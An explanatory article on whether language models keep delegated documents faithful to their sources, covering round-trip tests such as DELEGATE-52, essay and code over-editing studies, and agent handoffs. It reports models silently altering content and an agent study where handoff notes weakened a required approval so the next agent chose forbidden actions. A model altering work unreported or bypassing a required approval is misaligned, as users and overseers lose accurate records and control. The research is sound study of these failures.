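# Delegating document work to language models: whether the finished result stays true to its sources

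## Delegating a document task, and what a faithful result is

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models, and people now use them at work on their own documents. They supply a contract, a set of accounts or a folder of notes, say what they want done, and get a finished file back. Delegated work is a task that a person hands to a model in this way, checking few or none of the steps between the request and the result. The finished file usually looks complete, but it is harder to tell whether it still contains what the original documents contained, because that means reading both.

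*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well models preserve documents through long series of edits. One case in its test, DELEGATE-52, uses a real accounting ledger from the non-profit organisation Hack Club. One of the requests is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The model has to read every entry, work out its category and write it into the right file. It also receives five documents it does not need for the job, including a chart of accounts and the organisation's reimbursement policy. The model may move entries between files, but nothing in the request permits it to change their details, such as the date, payee or amount.

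Asking a chatbot how much Hack Club spent on travel differs from delegating a task because it leaves the ledger unchanged. A wrong answer may mislead the person who asked, but anyone can still add up the entries. After a model splits the ledger, the treasurer works from the model's files. Those files go to the auditor, or back to a model for the next task, and any error in them becomes part of the accounts.

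People also edit side by side with a model, pasting in a passage, reading the suggestion, keeping part of it and asking for another try. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, compared this with handing a task over. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the company's chat and Cowork products. In Claude Code, a tool Anthropic first built for programmers, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. The product alone doesn't show whether someone delegated the task, though, because those figures group Cowork with chat even though Anthropic designed Cowork for delegation. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported at Cowork's launch that the user gives Claude access to a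 folder, and the system plans the job and reads, edits and creates files there without waiting for step-by-step prompts.

Someone who sends only one prompt may still read the result, but reading takes time, and people usually delegate to save time. Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review what the model did. At Anthropic, non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents write, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

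### How much document work people hand over

The polling company Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Writing and editing was the most common use, at 51% of workers who used AI, or a little over a quarter of all US workers. In usage logs, Anthropic similarly found that 20% of work conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products produced a document or report, 7% an email draft and 6% an analysis or summary.

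Neither set of figures distinguishes between documents written from scratch and documents based on other documents, and only the second kind has sources to be faithful to. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of ChatGPT messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that writing made up about 40% of work messages in the study, and that two-thirds of all writing requests asked the model to edit, translate or critique text the user supplied. A critique doesn't change the text, so the share of writing requests in which the model could alter it is somewhat lower than two-thirds.

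It is less certain how much of this is delegation in the strict sense. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task rather than answer a question. The data exclude accounts that organisations manage for their staff. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into automation, where the user hands the task over with minimal back-and-forth, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. The Decoder reported that automation made up 45% of conversations and augmentation 52% in November 2025, after automation had briefly been ahead in August. Augmentation's share had risen slightly again by February, according to the March edition of Anthropic's index (Anthropic, 2026), so delegation in chat did not grow steadily. However, those percentages leave out much of the work that people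 now give to agents, and the index's June edition describes sessions as increasingly made up of long-running agent tasks. None of these studies counted how often people checked the file before using it.

### Faithfulness, and what it is not

A source document is one the person gives the model as the basis of the task, here the ledger. The deliverable is the finished file or text the model returns, here the set of category files. Faithfulness means that the deliverable keeps the content of the sources, except where the request calls for a change.

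Under that definition, whatever the deliverable presents as coming from the source has to be in the source, and whatever the user didn't ask to change has to survive. The exact characters can change if the content stays the same, so a ledger entry of "$1,200" is intact if the new file has "1,200.00 USD". Laban and colleagues apply the same principle in their scoring, where 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe counts as equal to 200 g, but 800 g counts as serious damage. A change of form does matter when the form is part of the content, as when a bank's software accepts only one date format.

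A silent alteration is an unrequested change, loss or addition of content that neither the deliverable nor the model's message discloses. Suppose two entries in the ledger have no category and the model leaves them out. The treasurer can quickly restore them if the model mentions the omission. But if the model says only that the split is complete, the organisation's books will be missing two entries and nobody will have a reason to check. "Silent" means that the recipient isn't told about the change, whether or not the model intended to hide it.

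Faithfulness is different from truth, because a faithful result keeps its source's mistakes. If the treasurer once typed $84 for a taxi that cost $48, a faithful split of the ledger keeps the $84, and a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats its mistakes. If a model silently corrected the fare, the accounts would be more accurate but the file would be unfaithful. The ledger would disagree with its backup for no visible reason, and the treasurer couldn't tell this correction from a change the model got wrong. It is better for the model to keep the figure and point out the doubt. A true statement from outside the report also makes a summary unfaithful if it is presented as one of the report's findings.

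A result can be faithful even if the model did not do the job. A model that returned the ledger unchanged would preserve every entry but be useless. Laban and colleagues had a language model classify 12,409 editing steps by how much of the instruction the tested model had attempted. It marked 16.7% as partial, meaning that the tested model had attempted some parts and skipped others. The researchers chose the sample to cover both good and bad results, so this share does not estimate how often partial edits happen in everyday use. Their more general concern is that a half-done edit changes less of the document, so a model can score well on preservation partly by doing less than the user wanted.

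Good style is another separate quality, and it can hide an alteration. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments, and requested several types of revision. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku returned a fluent passage in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and America is still not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a remark about production costs, which may come from the expert's comments or from elsewhere in the essay. Someone who saw only the edited version might find the logic odd, but would have no grounds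 to blame the edit.

### Four kinds of alteration

The ways in which a deliverable can depart from its sources fall into four groups. Here they are for the ledger, with invented entries:

- Loss: the ledger has a $412 flight, and none of the new files contains it.
- Distortion: the flight is in the travel file, but at $421.
- Addition: the travel file contains a hotel bill that was never in the ledger.
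- Failure to carry a change through: the treasurer also wanted all amounts in euros, and one of the files is still in dollars.

Laban and colleagues use only two classes, deletion and corruption. They count the elements of a document before and after a pair of edits, attribute any fall in the count to deletion, and treat the rest of the damage as corruption. This suits a program that has to sort thousands of results. But the invented hotel bill then counts as corruption, and if the flight goes missing at the same time, the two errors cancel out in the count.

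The finer sorting matters because a check that catches one kind of error can miss another. Counting entries reveals the missing flight but not the wrong price. Adding up the amounts reveals the wrong price, unless another error happens to offset it. A search for differences from the original will miss an unfinished conversion to euros, because the unconverted dollar amounts still match the ledger. The model left those amounts unaltered and the task is incomplete, but the text around them has changed, and so has their meaning in the finished set. Anyone who adds the files together to get the year's spending will now add dollars to euros.

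Some cases are borderline. If the model puts a printer under "Events" when the ledger lists it under "Equipment", it has distorted the record. If the ledger gives no category and the model has to choose one, the treasurer may disagree with the choice, but it doesn't contradict the source. The more judgement a request leaves to the model, the more of its errors will be arguable in this way.

### Edits and summaries

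Splitting the ledger is an edit, and an edit has a scope, which is the part of the document that the request authorises the model to change. Everything outside the scope should come back as it was, so a tester can check most of the file by comparing it with the original. Any difference outside the scope is a fault, even if it reads well. This comparison reveals over-editing, which means changing more than the request authorises. The tester has to check inside the scope separately to find under-editing, which means failing to make a requested change everywhere it applies.

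Now suppose the treasurer wants a single paragraph for the board on the year's spending. Even a good paragraph leaves out nearly every entry, so a line-by-line comparison with the ledger would show most of it missing and wouldn't help tell a good paragraph from a bad one. A tester has to take each claim in the paragraph instead and look for the entries that support it. This catches distortions and additions, but not bad omissions. If half of the year's money went on one event and the paragraph never mentions it, every sentence can be correct and the board will still get the wrong picture. Deciding which omissions are bad requires a view of what the board needs to know, and two competent accountants could reasonably differ about that.

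This is why no single test covers both. Laban and colleagues limit DELEGATE-52 to edits that a further instruction can undo, and acknowledge that this excludes lossy compression, deleting content and much rewriting for style. No instruction can turn a one-paragraph summary back into the ledger, because the summary no longer contains the information needed. A request to make a recipe more appealing, one of their examples, has many acceptable results, and there is no unique way to recover the original from any of them.

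A lot of office work mixes the two. A manager may ask for a staff handbook to be updated to reflect a long memo on travel rules. The chapters that the memo doesn't affect should come back unchanged, and a checker can compare them with the old handbook to see whether they did. The new travel chapter condenses the memo, so the checker has to trace each claim to the memo and then look for anything important the chapter left out. If the memo lowers the daily meal allowance, the old figure may also appear in an appendix that the request didn't mention.

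## How a model changes text it was not asked to change

A language model asked to correct one figure in a ledger often writes out the whole ledger again with the correction in it, so every entry in the new file is the model's own output. When a treasurer makes the same correction by hand, the other entries stay the same because the treasurer never touches them.

### Writing the whole document out again

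A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the instruction, the original document and the text written so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, and the process repeats. When the task is to copy, the original wording is usually by far the most likely continuation, so nearly all of it comes out right. But nothing in this process locks the words that should stay the same, so each one is a new prediction that could be wrong.

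Small error rates add up over a long file. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of copying 5,000 tokens without a mistake is then 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%, so roughly two files in five would contain at least one error. (The rate is invented, and real errors may come in clusters.)

Most of this copying is unnecessary. In the edits that *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) examined, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct result could have come from whole lines of the input. A targeted edit changes one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone. The model can issue a search-and-replace command with the old passage and the new one, or write a short program that alters the file. In the method *Copy-as-Decode* describes, the model names the lines to keep and the software inserts them straight from the original.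 The model can't miscopy text that the software carries over like this, because it doesn't generate that text.

Targeted edits can still go wrong. A command may change the wrong passage, or correct a payee's name in one entry and leave the error in nine others. Some requests affect the whole document, as when the treasurer wants the ledger split by category. Once the model has chosen a category for each entry, a program could move the entries unaltered, but only if the model uses a program for that step instead of rewriting the entries itself.

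Laban and colleagues tested whether tools of this kind protect a document. They gave four OpenAI models a basic harness, which is software that lets a model read files, write files and run code. They compared the results with those of the same models writing documents out directly. The models made 20 edits, half of which undid the other half, so the documents should have ended up unchanged. On a scale of 0 to 100 for similarity to the originals, the final documents scored on average 6 points lower with tools than without. GPT 5.4, the best of the four, scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

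That result, from April 2026, doesn't show whether targeted edits are safer, because the models often didn't make them. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%, and otherwise they mostly wrote the files out as before. Using tools also meant the models processed two to five times as much input, which can make them less accurate. The researchers had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete by itself, so the test included few tasks where targeted edits would easily do well.

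### What happened to student essays

Besides miscopying text by accident, a model may reword a passage that was fine as it stood. The essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, published in March 2026, looked for this. It used drafts by 86 students who had revised them in response to the expert's comments before ChatGPT existed, so their revisions show what people do with such comments without a model's help. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five different instructions, ranging from a grammar edit to an expansion of the essay, and ran each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

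The researchers measured the shift in meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers used the distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision to measure the size of the shift, and plotted the essays on a two-dimensional map to see the direction of the shift. They also compared how often each word occurred before and after revision, using a measure that is zero when the word frequencies match and rises as they diverge.

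The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance, in many different directions. When the three models made general revisions, they all moved the essays further and in much the same direction. They also changed word frequencies more. On that measure, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48 for general revisions with the expert's comments.

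A general revision invites changes, though, so the grammar edits are a better test of whether models leave alone what they should. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models significantly altered the meaning even here, but their figures suggest a weaker effect. Without expert comments in the prompt, a request for grammar edits shifted the essays' embeddings by only 0.010 to 0.013, measured with one of Google's embedding models. Adding the comments raised this to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. But the comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, which conflicted with the request for grammar edits, so some of the extra change may have come from following the comments.

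The study's results for what it calls minimal edits have a similar problem. It reports large shifts for these edits, but the prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a new text of similar length. When Gemini and GPT-5 mini followed this prompt, the essays shifted by 0.24 to 0.35, as measured with a different embedding model, MiniLM. The same models' grammar edits shifted them by 0.04 to 0.05. The study therefore shows that the amount of change depended heavily on the wording of the request, but not that models ignore a request to change as little as possible.

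A small average shift can still include serious errors. Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason for opposing self-driving cars by changing only a few words, though it made other changes to the passage too. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with a qualitative reading of examples, so the rate for grammar edits is unknown.

### Does distance between embeddings show a change of meaning?

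Embedding similarity only partly reflects meaning, because embeddings also respond to wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants. One says that more funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98, although they now contradict each other.

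*Focus On Facts* (2026) tested whether embeddings track facts. It used many texts, each with a rewrite that kept the facts in different words and a near-copy that altered them. An embedding that tracked facts would place the rewrite closer to the original. A general-purpose embedding model did this in 0.42% of cases. Training it specifically for this purpose raised the figure to 29.37%, so it still placed the altered near-copy closer about seven times in ten.

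Embeddings do respond to changes in meaning, but in ordinary text the change in wording usually affects them more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, whereas restating it takes a whole new sentence. In the paper's examples, a reversed statement shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a faithful restatement only about 6%. As that difference would suggest, reversal moved the embedding less than restatement in all 180 direct comparisons. A second experiment separated the effects of meaning and wording by also including reversals in new wording and restatements in similar wording. In that experiment, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

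This makes the size of a shift in the essay study weak evidence of whether the arguments survived. The models replaced many words, so a large shift would be expected even if every argument had survived, and a shift can be small even when a claim has been reversed. The common direction of the shifts still shows that the models were making the essays more alike, but the map can't show how much of this was a shared style and how much a shared opinion.

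### Code repairs that change more than the fault

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using computer programs. A program has tests that show whether it works, and if researchers break it themselves, they know exactly how small the repair can be. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short, correct Python functions and put one or two small bugs into each. A bug might turn "less than" into "less than or equal to", make a loop run once too often or replace a mean with a median. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. Half of the bugs could be fixed by changing a single token, and none required changing more than two lines.

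The researchers then asked models to fix the functions and measured how much they changed. They counted the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another, and divided by the length of the longer version. Write this distance as d, the broken function as C, the known repair as G and the model's repair as M. The excess edit is then

d(M, C) − d(G, C).

If a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong, the known repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model fixes the bug but changes 20 tokens in all, its repair has a distance of 0.20 and an excess of 0.19. The study calculated this only for repairs that passed the tests, so a high excess means the model fixed the bug but also changed code it could have left alone.

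The average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195. In one function that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 had an excess of 0.299, about four times Claude Opus 4.7's 0.075, and fixed fewer of the bugs.

A long repair isn't always a bad one, since a bug may have several good fixes. Zhu and colleagues therefore audited 100 repairs with a high excess. Of those they could judge, 82% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternatives. Three experienced developers also compared pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. In 97% of the pairs where they reached a decision, their choice of the repair more faithful to the original code matched the measure's result.

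Some of the unnecessary edits changed what the program did. Among 530 passing repairs with the highest excess, about a third altered the function's outputs or side effects, according to GPT-5.5's labels. Other models agreed only moderately about this category. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to fix a function that saved measurements one per line, and its repair saved them all as a single list. The tests still passed, so someone who relied on them would have missed the change, but another program that read the file line by line could have failed.

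Zhu and colleagues then added one clause to the request, telling the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". This lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's was already small. Stricter wording may work better. On one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the clause reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a limit of three edited lines reduced it to 0.024 without lowering the pass rate.

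These results probably overstate how much models over-edit uninvited, because the original request was "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as permission to add things. But two-thirds of the excess remained after the researchers added the clause. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar over-editing even though every model was told from the start to make minimal edits. It measures precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of programs with a precision of 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest precision, at 72%. Even Claude Code, an agent that could run the tests and try again, reached only about 50%. An instruction to preserve the rest reduces over-editing but doesn't reliably prevent it.

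### What explains the over-editing

Miscopying can't explain much of this. The functions in the study by Zhu and colleagues averaged about 110 tokens, and copying errors don't add 60 lines of working code. Lack of skill isn't a good explanation either. The extra clause made repairs smaller and more often correct, so the models could make small repairs but didn't by default. Larger models didn't solve the problem. In one family of coding models, the excess was 0.108 for the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and 0.127 for the version with 32 billion.

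The wording of the request is the best-established cause of unrequested changes, because the researchers changed one clause and kept everything else the same. Zhu and colleagues think models treat a request for a repair as a request for robust code, when the user only wants the fault removed. This explanation fits the result well, but the experiment shows only that the clause works, not how the model interprets the request without it.

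Experimental evidence also suggests that penalising unnecessary edits during training can reduce them. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depended only on passing the tests, the trained model had an excess of 0.189 on types of bug that weren't in its training. When the score also penalised unnecessary edits, the excess was 0.050 and the pass rate was slightly higher.

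Developers train many commercial models on people's ratings of their answers, which may be how the models got this habit. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that such training may favour prose that most readers find convincing over prose that keeps one writer's meaning. They noticed that the models' general revisions used more emotional words, both positive and negative, and more analytical language, as one might expect if the training rewarded persuasion. *HyperEdit* (2025) similarly argues that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on such ratings, gave priority to following instructions but allowed over-editing elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but the style could equally come from the text the models first learned from. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings, using the same grammar edits. The essay study compared only finished commercial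 models.

### Conditions that lose their force between agents

A model can also change a document's meaning while keeping the relevant words. This matters when several agents share a job, because each one may see only a note from the previous agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studies such handoffs. In one case, a company wants to send a summary of a vendor's security before a deadline, but its rules require a security review first. The first agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

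The researchers ran 1,296 trials with invented office tasks and six model configurations. In every trial, a reviewer with access to all the information had correctly identified a condition that blocked the action. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another model, which could see the note and the goal but not the full policy, chose what to do from a list of actions. The researchers varied how the note was produced and recorded whether the condition, as stated in the note, still restricted action. They counted the condition as weakened if the note left out an essential part, such as the permitted alternative, or turned the requirement into a caution.

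| Type of handoff note | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Existing plan placed before the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

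Those percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. The researchers designed most of the notes to put pressure on the condition, and they instructed the acting model to treat the note as authoritative and proceed despite cautions, so a forbidden action was likely once a requirement had become a caution. The trials do show that one model can identify a condition correctly and the next can still ignore it, even though the permission hasn't changed.

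A further experiment shows that the wording of the notes caused the bad decisions. Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 notes, nearly all with a weakened condition, through two setups of the acting model, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored the full condition in the same notes, the rate fell to zero. When they instead left the notes unchanged and told the model to check for authorisation before acting, the rate fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still had a weakened condition that could mislead the next agent or person to use them.

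This kind of distortion is hard to catch by comparing facts. The note may correctly report that the policy requires approval and that the approval is missing, but still mislead the reader about what they can do. A contract summary could make the same error by changing "payment is due only after inspection" to "payment is due, and an inspection is planned". Both versions mention the payment and the inspection, but only the first allows the buyer to withhold the money until the inspection is done.

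## Testing by editing a document and then undoing the edit

Researchers had put the bugs in the Python functions themselves, so they knew the smallest repair and could tell that models had over-edited. Office documents rarely come with a known right answer. To check a model's split of a ledger, someone would first have to split the ledger correctly by hand and do the same for every other document and request in the test.

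A round-trip test uses the original document as the answer key, so the tester doesn't have to prepare a separate one. The tester asks the model to edit the document and then undo the edit, and compares the result with the original. If the model made no mistakes, the two should have the same content.

### One round trip, step by step

In DELEGATE-52, the Hack Club ledger goes through a round trip in three steps:

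1. A model receives the ledger, several files it doesn't need, and an instruction to split the ledger into one file per expense category. It returns the category files.
2. In a new session, the same model receives the category files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in order of date. It returns the rebuilt ledger.
3. A program compares the rebuilt ledger with the original and calculates how similar they are.

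The second session has no record of the first, because otherwise the model could copy the original ledger from earlier in the conversation. The instructions also never mention that anyone will undo the edit, so the model has no reason to keep a spare copy.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, measured how much this kind of separation matters in a related task, checking formal specifications, which state in a precise, computer-readable language what a program must do. One model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the request behind it, and another model compares that description with the request. When the researchers showed the request to the first model as well, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the formal language. They suggest that a model that has read the request tends to echo it.

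In symbols, let s be the original document, which Laban and colleagues call the seed document, and let M be the model. The forward instruction x→ asks for the edit, and the backward instruction x← asks for its reversal. The round trip is then

t = M(s; x→) and ŝ = M(t; x←),

where t is the set of category files and ŝ is the rebuilt ledger. The similarity sim(s, ŝ) lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the program finds no difference in content.

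### From a round trip to a relay

A round trip that goes well ends with the document it started from, so another one can begin there. A relay is several round trips run one after another on the same document. After splitting and merging the ledger, the model might convert the amounts to euros and back, then split the entries by who received the money and merge them again. If ŝ₀ is the original document, round trip number i is

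tᵢ = M(ŝᵢ₋₁; xᵢ→) and ŝᵢ = M(tᵢ; xᵢ←).

The reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ⸝₂),

where the subscript is k divided by 2, because each round trip contains two edits. RS@2 is the score after one round trip, and RS@20, the final score in the main test, is the score after ten. The comparison is always with the original document and never with the previous round. If the model drops a $412 flight in the first round trip, every later edit starts from a ledger without that flight, and the score stays lower even if the model makes no further mistakes.

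Most documents in the test have fewer than ten edits, so the relay runs through all of a document's edits in random order, then starts again in a new order. Laban and colleagues compared this with repeating a single edit ten times. The two designs gave almost the same scores after one round trip, but after ten, the repeated edit had left documents roughly 20 points closer to the original for all four OpenAI models they tried. A relay score depends on how varied the edits are as well as how many there are, so it can't be converted into a fixed rate of damage per edit.

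### Where the method comes from

People used round trips to judge translation software long before they had language models. Someone who can't read Portuguese can have a text translated into Portuguese and back, then compare the result with the original. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested this method by running four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online translation systems. He scored the forward translations against human translations and the return translations against the original texts, using BLEU, a measure that counts matching words and phrases. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a second measure it was 0.61, which he also considered too weak to be useful.

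Somers's examples show that a round trip can make a translation look better or worse than it is. One system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, with "tat" left untranslated, and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Another sentence, an invitation to look at a home page, became quite acceptable Italian but returned as garbled English. Somers attributed the poor correlation to how the systems handled sentences that were too hard to analyse. They translated these word by word, so the same words tended to come back even if the translation was useless. The matching words then raised the BLEU score, even in the wrong order. He acknowledged that human graders might have reached a different result.

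*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) found that round trips do predict translation quality for systems built on neural networks, and attributed the earlier failures to older systems that copied words without translating them. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, applied the method to current language models. Their round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The comparison covered only six model configurations, so it is better evidence that round trips can rank models than that any particular score is accurate.

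Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) applied the idea to program code in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*. They took it from property-based testing, in which programmers check a general rule instead of individual answers. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file must give back the same file. In their version, a model describes a piece of code in English, the researchers delete the code, and the model writes it again from the description. The program's existing tests then show whether the new code works. Because a model's output varies between attempts, they averaged the result over several descriptions. Across seven models, the round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with a standard measure of coding ability on each of two test sets.

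A model may be able to guess deleted code from the code around it, so a round trip can succeed even when the description is poor. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with a comment that said only that something needed implementing. They subtracted the success rate with this comment from the success rate with the model's description and called the difference the forward lift. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, completed 8.3% of round trips with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help. DeepSeekCoder-33B completed 40.2% with a lift of 30.4 points.

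This control would be of little use for DELEGATE-52. No model could rebuild a ledger from an empty comment, so the lift would always be high. The danger with documents is instead that the model hardly edits the original, leaving too much of it in the edited version.

### The documents and edits in DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues published DELEGATE-52 in April 2026. It has 310 work environments in 52 domains, each a field of work with its own type of document. The domains include accounting, recipes, film subtitles, chess games, weaving patterns, crystal structures and Python code. Each environment contains a seed document, usually 5 to 10 reversible edits, and some files unrelated to the edits.

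The seed documents are real documents that the researchers found online, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or a few pages. The researchers avoided famous documents because a model that had memorised one could restore it without relying on the edited version. But all the documents were public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which could make the scores slightly too high.

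There are 2,125 edits, an average of about seven per environment. To make them realistic, the researchers and the AI agents that assisted them imagined people who might work with each document, such as an auditor or a board treasurer, and wrote down what those people would ask for. Every edit has to transform the existing content, because an edit that only added a section at the end could be undone by deleting that section.

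The distractors, files the task doesn't need, add 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the model being tested usually receives more irrelevant text than relevant. They cover related subjects, like files an assistant might find when searching a shared folder. A language model checked that none of them would make the task ambiguous, for instance by sharing a name with a task file or containing material that the model being tested could reasonably merge into the result.

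Before the main experiment, the researchers ran each edit and its reversal five times with GPT 5.2 and five times with GPT 5 Mini. If both models scored below 80%, a language model classified the cause as a bad instruction, a fault in the scoring or a mistake by the models. The researchers then repaired or deleted the faulty edits and ran the tests again.

### Scoring a recipe

The method depends on a good similarity function. A strict comparison of characters would count harmless changes of form, such as a different unit, as errors. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a parser for each domain, a program that turns text into structured data. The recipe parser produces lists of ingredients (with their quantities and units), steps and tips. A second program then compares the data from the two documents, so the order of the ingredients doesn't affect the result.

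In the recipe score, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Here is a simplified version in which every ingredient is either right or wrong and all of them count equally. If a recipe has ten ingredients and the model changes one quantity, the score is

0.4 × 9/10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96.

The real scoring can deduct much more for a large error, such as 800 g of butter instead of 200 g. Even so, the score measures how much of the content survived, according to weights the researchers chose, and not how much harm an error does. In the simplified version, a recipe that lost all its tips would score 0.80, but most cooks would prefer it to the recipe with four times the butter, which scored 0.96.

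The researchers tested each scoring program by deleting parts of a document. If K of a document's N parts are missing, its score must not exceed 1 − K/N, so a ledger that has lost 10 of its 100 entries can score at most 0.90. This test catches programs that are too lenient about missing content, but it sets no limit on the score when content is present but wrong.

### Would a simpler measure do?

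Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues also tried several ready-made ways of comparing texts. They tested them on 9,851 rebuilt documents, chosen to cover every domain and the whole range of scores. They compared each method with the parser scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the documents in the same order. GPT 5.4 came closest, with a correlation of 0.634. It acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and rated how well the content matched on a scale of 0 to 100.

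Part of that agreement was easy to get, since a document that comes back half as long has obviously lost something. Among documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, the judge's correlation with the parser scores fell to 0.474, which means it accounted for less than a quarter of their variation. Measures of character and word overlap reached about 0.4, as did an embedding model.

Overlap does badly because most of a document stays the same in an edit, so even a wrong result shares most of its text with the right one. In a code-editing test by Allamanis and colleagues, Gemini Pro reproduced the correct edit exactly in only 12.9% of attempts, but its overlap score averaged 73.7 out of 100. They point out that a program that returned its input unchanged would also score well on overlap.

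Laban and colleagues use the parser score as the standard in their comparison. A correlation of 0.474 means that the LLM judge and the parser often disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right. The researchers conclude that generic measures miss fine differences in meaning. The experiments in which reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than rephrasing it are separate evidence of this for embeddings. The evidence is weaker for the LLM judge. In the specification checks by Amster and colleagues, a judge comparing two brief English descriptions was right about 88% to 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful cases. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on a few sentences is much easier than grading several pages, so this doesn't contradict the lower figure, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the judge was wrong in every disagreement. Expert graders could settle the matter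 by scoring a sample of the disputed documents without seeing either result.

### Can a formatting slip count as lost content?

If a model returns every entry in the ledger but writes the dates in a format the parser can't read, the parser may recover no entries. The score could then fall to zero, even though a person would find nothing missing.

Laban and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. Their programs can correct common slips before parsing, such as extra spaces, different quotation marks or changed capitalization in keywords. While developing each domain, they inspected round trips that scored below 0.1 to separate bad output from parser failures. When the parser was at fault, they made it more tolerant and repeated the test. They still expect unusual cases to cause a small bias, which they don't quantify.

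The checks may have missed some failures. They used two OpenAI models, so a formatting habit found only in another company's models could have gone undetected and lost those models points. The later round of checks looked only at edits on which both models did badly, so it would miss a parser that failed occasionally on an edit that usually went well. The checks also used single round trips, whereas a document in a relay goes through 20 edits and may pick up odd formatting along the way.

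Rare parser failures matter because most of the damage in the main results comes from sudden large drops in score, and a parser failure would look like one. The researchers also found that LLM judges and embeddings tended to give high ratings to documents with low parser scores. They take this to mean that a badly damaged document can look fine, but an intact document that the parser couldn't read would produce the same pattern. Checking whether scores recover later in a relay could help tell the two apart, since a model can easily fix a date format but can't reliably restore a lost entry.

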